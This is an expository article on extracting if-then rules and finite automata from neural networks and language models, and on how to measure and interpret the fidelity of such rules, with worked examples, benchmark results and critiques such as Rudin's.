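# Global logic-rule explanations of neural language models and their fidelity

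## What is a rule explanation of a language model?

A rule explanation of a language model replaces the model, or one part of it, with a fixed set of readable if-then rules that should give the same output on every input. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, one rule might be that if the review contains "dull", the answer is negative. Some explanations instead use a finite automaton, a short computer program or another fixed procedure that a person can follow by hand. This work belongs to rule extraction, a field that developed around small neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) described the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

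Rule explanations are needed because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and the effect of one input usually depends on the values of many others. Craven gives several reasons for wanting something more legible, including that users want to check how a system in a position of trust, such as one for medical diagnosis, reaches its decisions, and that scientists may want to learn from regularities the network has picked up. With text, an auditor can search a rule list for spurious cues, which are conditions that happen to go with the right answer in the training data but have no bearing on it. For example, a rule might mark a review as positive because it names a famous director. The rules also let a person predict the network's answer to a new text without running the network. All of these uses depend on how well the rules match the network, since an audit of the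 rules applies to the network only to the extent that the two agree.

### Language models in brief

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The word "unwatchable", for example, might be split into "un", "watch" and "able". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

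A text classifier gives one label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. *Neural Sequence Modeling Part 2* (Mueller, 2026) turns a classifier into a language model by replacing its output layer with one the size of the vocabulary. This change matters a lot for rule extraction because a classifier's rule ends in one of a few labels, while a language model's rule has to raise or lower the probabilities of particular next tokens among tens of thousands.

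Two network designs recur in the literature. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin write the update as

h_t = g(U h_{t−1} + W x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the current token, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous token, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a nonlinear function. The same U and W apply at every step. In principle the state can hold information from the very first word.

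The transformer, the standard design for large language models, stacks two kinds of layers. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, as working on a single position in the text, and attention layers as combining information from several positions. An attention layer consists of several heads. At each token, a head computes attention weights over that token and the ones before it, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. In "not, in the end, a great film", a head could bring information about "not" to the position of "great", where an MLP layer could combine the two. The numbers a network computes while producing its output are called activations and, unlike the weights learned in training, they change with the text.

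### What the rules consist of

The smallest part of a rule is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of an input, such as "the review contains 'dull'". Predicates can also describe the inside of the network. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) treats a neuron as a predicate that is true when its activation reaches a chosen threshold. A condition such as "neuron 12 is above 0.4" means little to a reader until someone translates it into a condition on the text, a step called grounding.

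An AND of predicates or their negations makes a clause: "contains 'great' and does not contain 'not'". Several clauses joined by OR give a rule in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. If p₁ stands for "contains 'great'", p₂ for "contains 'not'" and p₃ for "contains 'moving'", then

(p₁ ∧ ¬p₂) ∨ p₃ ⇒ positive

is a DNF rule for positive reviews. One true clause is enough, and the order of the clauses makes no difference. Usage varies here: Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, calls an AND a term and keeps the word "clause" for an OR.

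Rivest's paper introduced the decision list, a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" rules in which order matters because the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. An example is "if the review contains 'not', negative; else if it contains 'great', positive; else negative". "Not a great film" meets the first two conditions and is labeled negative because the "not" rule comes first. Formally, a decision list is a series of pairs of conditions and outputs (f₁, v₁), …, (f_r, v_r) in which the last condition is always true, and the output for an input x is the v_j with the smallest j for which f_j(x) is true. Rivest describes a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

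A predicate that only checks whether a word is present does not depend on the word's position. A skip-gram rule captures some word order because it fires when one token appears anywhere before another. The rule "'not' … 'great' → negative" fires on "not, I fear, a great film" but not on "great, and not too long". For next-token prediction, the rule's conclusion is a token instead of a label. Friedman and colleagues, who credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2021), give an example in which a Canadian city followed at some distance by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

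A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) takes account of the order of its whole input. It moves between a finite number of states as it reads one symbol at a time, and accepts or rejects the input according to the state it ends in. For example, an automaton for positive reviews might start in an accepting state, move to a rejecting state at each "not", and return at each "but". It would accept "not subtle but fun" and reject "fun but not subtle". Rules for recurrent networks typically take this form, as the review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* notes, because these networks also carry a state from token to token.

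Any of these forms can serve as a global explanation, one description meant for all inputs. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for instance that a given review came out negative because of the word "not". Researchers drew the contrast early: *The truth is in there* (1997) sets the process behind a specific decision apart from the totality of knowledge in a network. Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. The "not" that accounts for one verdict may have no effect on the next, and a global rule has to state when it counts. (Craven uses the same pair of words in another sense, "global" for rules that run from inputs straight to outputs and "local" for rules about individual units.)

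### Two routes from a network to its rules

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the field to Gallant, who in 1988 presented a routine for extracting rules from a simple network. By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need classifying, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the categories the names still used today. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods derive rules for the units inside the network and then combine them. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

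Craven gives a decompositional example small enough to check by hand. The network has five yes-or-no inputs, x₁ to x₅, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It adds the weights of the true inputs, subtracts 9, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the result is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because x₃ and x₄ don't have negative weights. So "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅" is a valid rule. It needs the condition on x₅ because the result can fall to −3 when x₅ is true. Two other rules, "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅" and "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", cover the remaining inputs that produce a "yes". Joined by OR, the three rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs, and they follow directly from the arithmetic that produces its outputs.

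Extracting rules is usually harder for larger networks. Each of n yes-or-no inputs can appear in a clause, appear negated or be absent, which makes 3ⁿ candidate clauses. That is 243 for five inputs and more than 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce the count to 2ⁿ, which still grows exponentially. Methods that extract rules one unit at a time must also assume that each hidden unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch. Craven points out that even when this assumption holds, a correct rule about a unit can be hard to interpret, because one hidden unit may contribute to many features and one meaningful feature may be spread over many units.

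*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) used the pedagogical approach with an algorithm called TREPAN. TREPAN produces a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each path from the top to an answer amounts to a clause. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data towards the bottom of the tree because few training examples reach it. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle, a source of answers for any input. It generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path so far and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. TREPAN first extends the tree at the point where doing so could most increase its agreement with the network. It ranks each point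 by the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree.

TREPAN does not depend on the network's design and could extract a tree equally well from another kind of opaque model. It is less suited to language because it generates inputs by drawing each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data. Drawing the words of a film review this way would produce incoherent text, and the network's outputs on such text may be a poor guide to how it classifies real reviews.

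### Fidelity and accuracy on six reviews

Craven and Shavlik scored their trees on accuracy, the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which it agrees with the network. The two scores can differ. In a made-up example, a network labels film reviews, and its explanation is a list of two rules with a default: if the review contains "not", negative; else if it contains "great", positive; else negative.

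| Review | True label | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great film. | positive | positive | positive |
| Not a great film. | negative | negative | negative |
| Dull from start to finish. | negative | negative | negative |
| Great actors, wasted. | negative | positive | positive |
| Not to be missed. | positive | negative | negative |
| Funny only by accident. | negative | positive | negative |

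The rules agree with the network on five of the six reviews, a fidelity of 83 per cent. They match the true label on four, an accuracy of 67 per cent, while the network matches it on three. On "Great actors, wasted" and "Not to be missed", the rules make the same mistakes as the network, which lowers their accuracy but is what a good imitation should do. On the last review the rules are right and the network is wrong, which lowers their fidelity.

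Changing the list to improve fidelity can reduce accuracy, and vice versa, a conflict that Zhou named the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Adding the rule "if the review contains 'funny', positive" before the default raises fidelity to six out of six but lowers accuracy to three, the network's own score. Adding "if the review contains 'wasted', negative" at the top of the original list instead raises accuracy to five but lowers fidelity to four. Zhou advises disregarding fidelity when the goal is an accurate classifier that people can read, and disregarding accuracy when the goal is to understand a particular trained network.

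The same thing happens on real data. In one of Craven and Shavlik's tests, on recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the extracted tree had an accuracy of 87.6 per cent and a fidelity of 85.7 per cent, while the network had an accuracy of 90.6 per cent. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6 sequences in every 100. Those cases raised the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity.

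Zhou goes further and treats faithful copying of a network's behaviour as the way to learn how it works. The six reviews give some reason to doubt this. The list with the added "funny" rule matches the network on all of them, but so does a quite different list, which gives negative if the first word is "not" or "dull" and positive otherwise. The two lists differ on "A tender film", which the first labels negative and the second positive. More reviews would separate these two, though other lists could still match the network equally well. Even a list that agreed with the network on every review ever written might test for words that play no part in the network's own computation. Counting matching answers therefore cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the rules match what causes the output inside the network.

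## How is fidelity measured, and what does a high score show?

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate. If N(x) is the network's output for an input x and R(x) is the output of the rules, then

fidelity = P(R(x) = N(x)), for x drawn from a distribution D

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model.

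The score depends on D as well as on the rules. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane, then fitted a simple surrogate around each of 50 points where the network was almost undecided. On Burger's score, 1 means exact agreement with the network's probabilities and 0 means no improvement on a constant prediction. The surrogates averaged 0.742 over each point's whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the point itself. Only about 4 per cent of the test inputs fell that close, so poor agreement there had little effect on the overall figure. These were local surrogates, but the arithmetic is the same for a global rule set. If 2 per cent of reviews are sarcastic, rules that fail on all of them can still score 98 per cent.

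### When one answer dominates

Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 reviews positive and 50 negative. The rule "always positive" has a fidelity of 95 per cent, although it contains no information about how the network identifies the 50 negative reviews. A second rule set finds 40 of those 50 but also labels 60 of the other reviews negative. It is far more informative, but its fidelity is only 93 per cent.

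Several other measures correct for this. Macro-F1 starts with two figures for each class. Precision is the share of the rules' answers in that class that the network also gives, and recall is the share of the network's answers in that class that the rules reproduce. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for two classes is

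MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

These abbreviations usually describe predictions compared with true labels, but for fidelity the network's output replaces the true label. In the example, TP is the number of reviews both the rules and the network classify as negative (40), TN the number both classify as positive (890), FP the number only the rules classify as negative (60), and FN the number only the network classifies as negative (10). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also describes Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement two unrelated classifiers would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement, kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

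| Measure | "Always positive" | Second rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Agreement averaged over the two classes | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.54 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Every measure except the plain agreement rate puts the second rule set well ahead.

### Agreement that comes from being right

Two accurate classifiers must agree often, whether or not one explains the other. If the network is right on a share a of inputs and the rules on a share b, they disagree on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of inputs, which happens when their mistakes never overlap. So they agree on at least a + b − 1 of inputs. They agree on at most 1 − |a − b|, because the more accurate one must be right on at least |a − b| of inputs where the other is wrong. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate might agree on anywhere from 80 to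 100 per cent of inputs.

On easy tasks, fidelity can be high simply because the network and the rules are both accurate. If a network is 98 per cent accurate, any rule set with the same accuracy has a fidelity of at least 96 per cent, even if someone wrote it without ever running the network. Craven and Shavlik's promoter experiment is a less extreme case. The network was 90.6 per cent accurate and the tree 87.6 per cent, so fidelity had to lie between 78.2 and 97.0 per cent. Two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 80.5 per cent of cases. The tree's actual fidelity was 85.7 per cent, only about 5 points higher.

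One stronger test uses only the inputs that the network gets wrong and asks how often the rules make the same mistake:

error-following = P(R(x) = N(x), given that N(x) is not the true label)

Fidelity can be measured as the share of the network's errors that the rules reproduce. A rule set that had learned the task perfectly but nothing about the network would score zero. In the example of the six film reviews, the network makes three mistakes and the original rules reproduce two of them. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules over a classifier's internal features reproduced 66.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 50.9 per cent for rules about words.

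In that comparison, Gao and colleagues gave both kinds of rules the same data, number of conditions and fitting procedure, so that only the source of the conditions differed. Without a baseline of equal size, a reader cannot tell whether a good score comes from the method or from a long list of rules. Gao and colleagues also reported how often always giving the same answer would match the classifier.

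### How much a clean test proves

A rule set may pass every test and still disagree with the network on other inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 tests, this limit is about 1 per cent. If a service classifies a million texts a day, there could therefore be 10,000 disagreements a day even after a perfect score on the 300 tests. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a disagreement.

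The bound assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the texts on which people will rely on the rules, and that nobody adjusted the rules after seeing the results. It also concerns only the average input, so it gives little assurance to an auditor who worries about a rare trigger phrase or about someone searching for inputs that the rules misjudge.

### Next tokens and whole sequences

A language model's output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so there is more than one way to match it. Top-1 agreement is the share of contexts in which the rules and the model have the same most probable token. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, also uses the variational distance between the two distributions p and q,

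d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common, and it equals the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn p into q.

The two measures can disagree. In the previous section's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", which leaves 0.23 for all other tokens. A rule that gives "all" 0.90, "the" 0.05 and scales down the rest to 0.05 matches the top token, but its distance is 0.46. A rule that gives "all" 0.37, "the" 0.40 and leaves the rest unchanged gets the top token wrong, but its distance is only 0.07. Top-1 agreement is the relevant measure for predicting what the model will write when it always picks the most likely token, while the distance is more informative when the model samples from the distribution.

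Next-token scores also depend on whether the rule is chosen before or after the model's prediction is known. Nguyen compares each prediction with a collection of rules and keeps the closest one. The top-1 agreement, 79 per cent on a set of simple children's stories, therefore measures how often some rule in the collection fits a prediction that is already known. Nguyen calls the approximation descriptive and not explanatory because it does not determine in advance which rule will apply. A rule set in the sense used here must determine this.

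For sequences, a stricter standard is agreement at every position:

P(R(x₁…x_t) = N(x₁…x_t) for every t from 1 to T)

A measure that requires agreement at every position counts a text as a failure if the automaton gives several wrong outputs before reaching the right one at the end. If rules agree with a model at 99 per cent of positions and the disagreements are independent, they agree throughout a 100-token text only 37 per cent of the time. The figure is higher when disagreements cluster in a few difficult texts, so it's worth reporting both the per-position and whole-text rates.

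### Inputs unlike the extraction data

Most fidelity tests use held-out examples from the same source as the data used for extraction. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines fidelity when the inputs change. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening ones. They then simplified the second attention layer and compared the simplified model with the original on three kinds of string: familiar bracket patterns, new patterns, and deeper nesting than in training.

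One simplification cut the vectors that determine attention down to four dimensions. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model deviated from it considerably, so anyone relying on the simplification would have underestimated the network. Another simplification put all of the attention on the single highest-scoring position. It was faithful except on deeper nesting, where it slightly outperformed the original and would have led people to overestimate the network.

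Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, with the largest gaps on tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other cues to the next bracket. The models were small and the simplifications were not rule sets, but one simplification grouped activation vectors into clusters, which is also a common first step in extracting automata from recurrent networks.

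In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The rules "accept if there are as many closing brackets as opening ones" and "accept if the brackets nest properly" both fit all of the training data. Every network was at least 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test strings, so by the a + b − 1 bound both rules had a fidelity of at least 99 per cent to all 270. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, another mostly rejected them, and a small third group classified them by their first symbol. On these strings, the nesting rule's fidelity to a network in the first group fell from at least 99 per cent to almost zero.

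Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on ordinary strings. Networks with heads that tracked violations of nesting usually rejected the new strings, although switching off parts of a network (ablation) indicated that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts whether a language model will answer correctly on unusual inputs by checking whether it still uses the mechanism that causes its correct answers on ordinary ones. Both studies use a network's internals to predict behaviour that counting outputs on familiar data can't reveal.

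Testing on artificial inputs is also limited, because many of them could never occur. When Burger varied census records at random, about 73 per cent of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, for instance by containing a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between columns didn't help. A disagreement on an impossible record, or on a scrambled review, may not matter in practice.

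### Is an imperfect explanation wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". She argues that if one matched the original model completely, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation or the model. Rudin would prefer to build a readable model from the start. Where people fit approximations, she suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

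A defender of approximations can answer that usefulness comes in degrees. Gao and colleagues build this into their definition by looking for the smallest set of conditions whose disagreement with the classifier stays below a preset tolerance. A user with access to the network can also run both the rules and the network on any single input and check whether the outputs match, which addresses part of Rudin's worry about not knowing which cases are wrong. Li and colleagues give a more philosophical defence, taking the instrumentalist view that a scientific model is justified by predicting observations, even if the things it describes don't literally exist.

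Rudin's own alternative is also harder to apply to language. Her evidence that simple models are as accurate as complex ones comes mainly from structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences. The words of a review don't form such columns, so a short, readable model may be much less accurate than a transformer.

Still, the disagreements may matter most. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical values. Some surrogates had high fidelity but missed the network's gains in accuracy over a simpler model, and in several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Rules with 90 per cent fidelity can similarly reproduce the easy decisions and leave out whatever made the network worth explaining. Such rules are adequate for roughly predicting the network's answers on familiar text,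 but they are a poor basis for ruling out a rare fault, which could lie entirely within the 10 per cent of cases where they disagree with it.

### The same answers for different reasons

Rudin's second objection is that even rules that match a model's outputs 100 per cent of the time can use different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

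Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced the opposite error, with rules that left out race even though the model used it. They first prove that a rule with perfect fidelity can still be wrong about which features the model uses. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. If the model outputs "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0 and the rule outputs "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0, their outputs will always match, even though the model doesn't use x₁.

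They then built a classifier for bail decisions from the records of about 32,000 defendants. It used race and gender, the two features that law students in the study most wanted to exclude. The classifier was a readable set of rules. Each of 41 students saw either those rules or one of three explanations of the classifier, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
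|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelity scores are almost the same, so they can't account for the difference in trust. Each group had only about ten students, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the last two rule sets to mislead, so the experiment can't establish how often ordinary extraction has this effect. But a method that optimizes only for fidelity doesn't favor the feature the model uses over another that occurs with it, and words in text often occur together. If nearly every review with "tedious" also contains "overlong", rules about either word will score about the same.

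Changing the input can separate such cases. Deleting "overlong" but leaving "tedious" should have the same effect on the rules as on the network. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind to see whether one language model can stand in for another. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. They scored each pair of models by r², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. The median was 0.718 for the answers but 0.451 for the shifts, so models often gave similar answers while relying on different sentences. Some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For one pair, r² was 0.66 over all questions but 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues split the questions by correct answer.

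Deletion tests still measure behaviour, though in more detail than a count of matching answers. They can show that the network's answer depends on "tedious", but not how the network gets from that word to its answer. A claim about mechanistic faithfulness also needs evidence from inside the network, such as ablation results.

### Fidelity before and after grounding

A rule about a network's internal activations may match the network very well but score lower once it is expressed in terms of the input. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *LogicXGNN* for graph networks, which process data such as molecules, represented as atoms joined by bonds. Earlier methods extracted rules over abstract concepts inside the network, measured fidelity on those concepts, and only then illustrated each concept with a fragment of a molecule. Geng and colleagues instead apply the rules in the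 form the reader sees, so a rule fires only if the molecule contains the fragment. If no rule fires, or if rules for several classes fire, they count the case as a disagreement. They also weight the classes so that the most common one doesn't dominate the score.

On a dataset about which molecules can enter the brain, an earlier method called GraphTrail had a fidelity of 97.17 per cent in concept space but 50.00 per cent after grounding. None of its fragments was a valid piece of a molecule in the data, so they never matched anything and every molecule received the same answer, which scores 50 per cent when two classes have equal weight. Geng and colleagues' own method scored 85.32 per cent. Part of GraphTrail's drop came from a programming error that its developers have acknowledged, and other drops were smaller. On a dataset about mutations, for example, its fidelity fell from 73.90 to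 65.93 per cent. Even so, the failure of the final explanations could not be detected from the concept-space score.

The same gap can occur with text. Suppose a rule about neurons disagrees with the network on 5 per cent of reviews, and replacing "neuron 12 is above 0.4" with "the review contains 'refund'" produces a new rule that disagrees with the old one on 10 per cent. The two rates at most add up, by an inequality that Lakkaraju and Bastani use in their proofs, so the readable rule disagrees with the network on no more than 15 per cent. Its fidelity could be as low as 85 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the neuron rule. A rule set with many predicates has a translation error for each, and their combined effect on fidelity can be determined only by testing the final wording.

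## Can a recurrent network be turned into a finite automaton?

Recurrent networks and finite automata both carry a state from one symbol to the next, but an automaton has a fixed and usually small number of states, while a network's hidden state can take a huge range of values. Any recurrent network that runs on a computer is technically a finite automaton, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. But a hidden state of 400 numbers at 32 bits each allows 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ different states, far too many for anyone to read, so the practical question is whether a much smaller automaton gives the same answers.

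Most experiments use formal languages, which are sets of strings that meet an exact condition, such as "an even number of a's". The network learns to accept the strings in the language and reject all others. Researchers can then compare the extracted automaton with one they know to be correct.

### Clustering the hidden states

The older method assumes that a well-trained network's hidden states already form distinct groups that correspond to the states of an automaton. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, followed these steps:

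1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
3. Treat each cluster as a state of the automaton. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster the network moves to next, and keep only the most frequent transition.
4. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart, which does not change the set of strings it accepts.

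Suppose a network that recognizes strings with an even number of a's has a hidden state of one number, which is near 0.1 after an even number of a's and near 0.9 after an odd number. With K = 2, the clusters match these two groups. Reading "a" always switches the cluster and reading "b" never does, so the method recovers the correct two-state automaton.

Too few clusters can produce a wrong automaton. The language "the number of a's is a multiple of three" needs three states, one for each remainder. If remainders 1 and 2 end up in the same cluster, reading "a" there sometimes leads to the cluster for remainder 0 and sometimes back to the same cluster, so the transitions look random even though the network is deterministic. If the transition to remainder 0 is more frequent, the method keeps only that one and returns an automaton for "an even number of a's".

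Having too many clusters does less harm, because minimisation can merge the duplicates, but it takes more computation. An earlier variant by Omlin and Giles (1996) divides the range of each hidden value into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per value, 50 hidden values give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried it on networks of that size and larger. The extraction didn't finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost none of the 1,000-symbol test strings.

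Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of seven small languages and extracted an automaton from each network with every K from 3 to 15. Depending on the language, 50 to 100 per cent of the 130 automata were exactly right, with an average of 75 per cent. Most of the failures came at small values of K. Kolen had argued in 1994 that tiny differences in a network's starting state could grow as it reads and make extraction unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the starting state made little difference once K was large enough.

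"Right" here means that the automaton classifies strings correctly for the language, which is a measure of task accuracy, not fidelity to the network. For one language, a partly trained network scored 0.55 out of 1 on strings of 200 symbols, while the automaton extracted from it had a perfect score. Such an automaton recognises the language better than the network does, which makes it a poor description of what the network does with long strings.

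### Seven grammars and five kinds of network

The seven languages are the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark from 1982. Their strings consist of 0s and 1s, and their automata have at most six states. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the grammars into three levels of complexity.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Complexity |
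|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | low |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | low |
| 3 | An even run of 0s follows every odd run of 1s | middle |
| 4 | No "000" anywhere | middle |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | high |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | high |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | low |

The levels depend on r, the share of all strings of length N that the grammar accepts. The complexity is the limit, as N grows, of

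H = 1 + log₂(r(1 − r)) / N

Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, so r is 2⁻ᴺ and H approaches 0. Grammar 5 accepts half of the strings of any even length, so H approaches 1. H does not fully explain difficulty, because the trivial language "the first symbol is 1" also contains half of all strings and so has H = 1. Grammar 5 is hard because changing any single symbol in a string of even length reverses the answer, so the network has to take every symbol into account.

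Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of recurrent network. One was the simple network described at the start, also called an Elman network. Two others, the LSTM and the GRU, are widely used and have gates that control what the state keeps and discards. A fourth, the second-order network, multiplies hidden values by input values. All the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training strings. On the easier grammars, each kind yielded some correct automata. On grammars 5 and 6, the second-order networks still yielded some, but the LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks yielded none.

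A possible explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that an LSTM or GRU need not keep its states far apart, because its gates can respond to them differently anyway. K-means groups points by distance, so it would miss the distinction. Weiss and colleagues support this explanation with a different method, which recovered all seven grammars from GRUs in under two seconds each. They trained their own networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it indicates that the obstacle was the clustering and not a lack of automaton-like behaviour in GRUs.

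### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues built their method on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the language contains a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher.

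L* can be worked by hand for "an even number of a's", with the symbols a and b. It begins with the empty string, written ε, and the strings one symbol longer:

| String | Answer |
|---|---|
| ε | accept |
| a | reject |
| b | accept |

The empty string becomes the first state. The network gives the same answer for "b" as for the empty string, so L* provisionally treats "b" as leading back to that state. The answer for "a" is different, so "a" becomes a second state, and L* queries its extensions. The network accepts "aa", which therefore leads back to the first state, and rejects "ab", which stays in the second. Every state now has a transition for every symbol, so after five membership queries L* proposes a two-state automaton, which is correct, in which "a" switches states and "b" leaves the state unchanged.

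With "the number of a's is a multiple of three", the first proposal is wrong. The network rejects both "a" and "aa", so L* initially treats them as the same state and proposes an automaton that rejects every string containing an "a". The string "aaa" is a counterexample. From it L* obtains a new test, which is to add one more "a" to each string:

| String | Answer | Answer after one more "a" |
|---|---|---|
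| ε | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |

The rows for "a" and "aa" now differ, so L* separates them and finds the third state. The clustering example failed because of the same confusion, but here a counterexample corrects it.

Membership queries only require running the network, but equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, which they treat as the states of a second, rougher automaton. They start with a single region containing all hidden states and trace both automata in parallel.

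Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Because that automaton has no redundant states, there must be some ending that makes it accept one string and reject the other. The search adds this ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the L* automaton, that extended string is a counterexample. If the two classify both strings the same way, the region is too coarse, and the method splits it in two. For "an even number of a's", the strings ε and "a" initially lead to the same region, but the network accepts one and rejects the other, so the method first splits that region.

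This procedure never produces a false counterexample, because it checks each one against the network. It also splits a region only when specific strings show that a split is necessary, so the user doesn't have to guess K in advance. But even when the two automata agree completely, the network may differ from both.

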